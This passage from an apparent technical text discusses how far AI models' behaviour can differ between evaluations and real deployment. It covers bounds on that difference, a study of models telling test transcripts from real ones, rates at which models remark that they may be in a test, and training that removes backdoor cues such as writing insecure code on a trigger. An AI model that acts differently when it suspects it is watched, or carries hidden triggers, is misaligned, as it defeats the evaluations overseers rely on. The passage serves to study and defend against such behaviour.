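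The same work gives the example of an agent that must cross a grid containing lava. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. If the agent takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing, it never takes one in tests but takes one half the time in deployment. The presence or absence of guardrails gives 0.216 nats of information about whether the agent is in a test or in deployment, so the bound on the difference between the two shortcut rates is 0.66. The actual difference is 0.5.

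This inequality compares behaviour rather than errors, so it has no λ. But a difficulty similar to the one λ measures returns if the same action is acceptable in a test and harmful in deployment. For instance, deleting a file does no damage in a simulation but might on a customer's computer.

I(Z; R) also includes every difference between the settings, even those that the model cannot detect. If tests and real use never look exactly alike, I(Z; R) reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats, and the bound is vacuous. It would be more useful to measure how well a particular model can tell tests from real use.

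Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their deployment data came from the institute's use of Claude Code, a programming assistant. They summarised the tasks in these records and had the tested model redo them while a second language model simulated the users and the computer. They then showed each model a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Most models did slightly worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

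If no method could distinguish the two kinds of transcript with more than 62% accuracy, the total variation distance between them would be at most 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24. The rate of any behaviour could then differ by at most 24 percentage points. A model that never misbehaved in tests might still misbehave in up to 24% of real cases, so even near-chance accuracy doesn't rule out a large difference in behaviour.

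However, the measured accuracy, like that of a domain classifier, gives only a lower limit on how separable the settings are, because other prompts or a more capable model might do better. A model's answer to a direct question also does not establish what affects its actions. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), experiments suggest that detecting a test, changing behaviour because of it and representing the difference internally can vary partly independently.

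The near-chance result also applies only to ordinary programming tasks. Souly and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. But the models could still distinguish these tests from the deployment data, often by pointing to the high stakes. The pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of test cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

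Souly and colleagues note that suspicion caused by the task itself may do less harm to an evaluation. If the same high-stakes task came up in deployment, the model might suspect a test there too and behave the same way. Checking this would require records of real high-stakes work, but the models were probably not yet doing such work. In that case, the developer lacks even the unlabelled target data that every method of unsupervised adaptation assumes.

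Newer models may make such comparisons harder. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) left GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

Developers could also train a model to ignore the differences. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, used gradient reversal, the technique in DANN, to remove cues about the setting from a model's internal features. The experiments used models with deliberately built-in faults, such as writing insecure code only when a particular cue appeared. This training reduced the faults without a measurable loss on the intended tasks. In some cases, though, a classifier could still read the cue from the features after the bad behaviour had stopped, and in others the behaviour returned as the pressure to hide the cue increased.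 Santos-Grueiro also cautions that if a classifier cannot find the cue, this does not prove that the information is gone.
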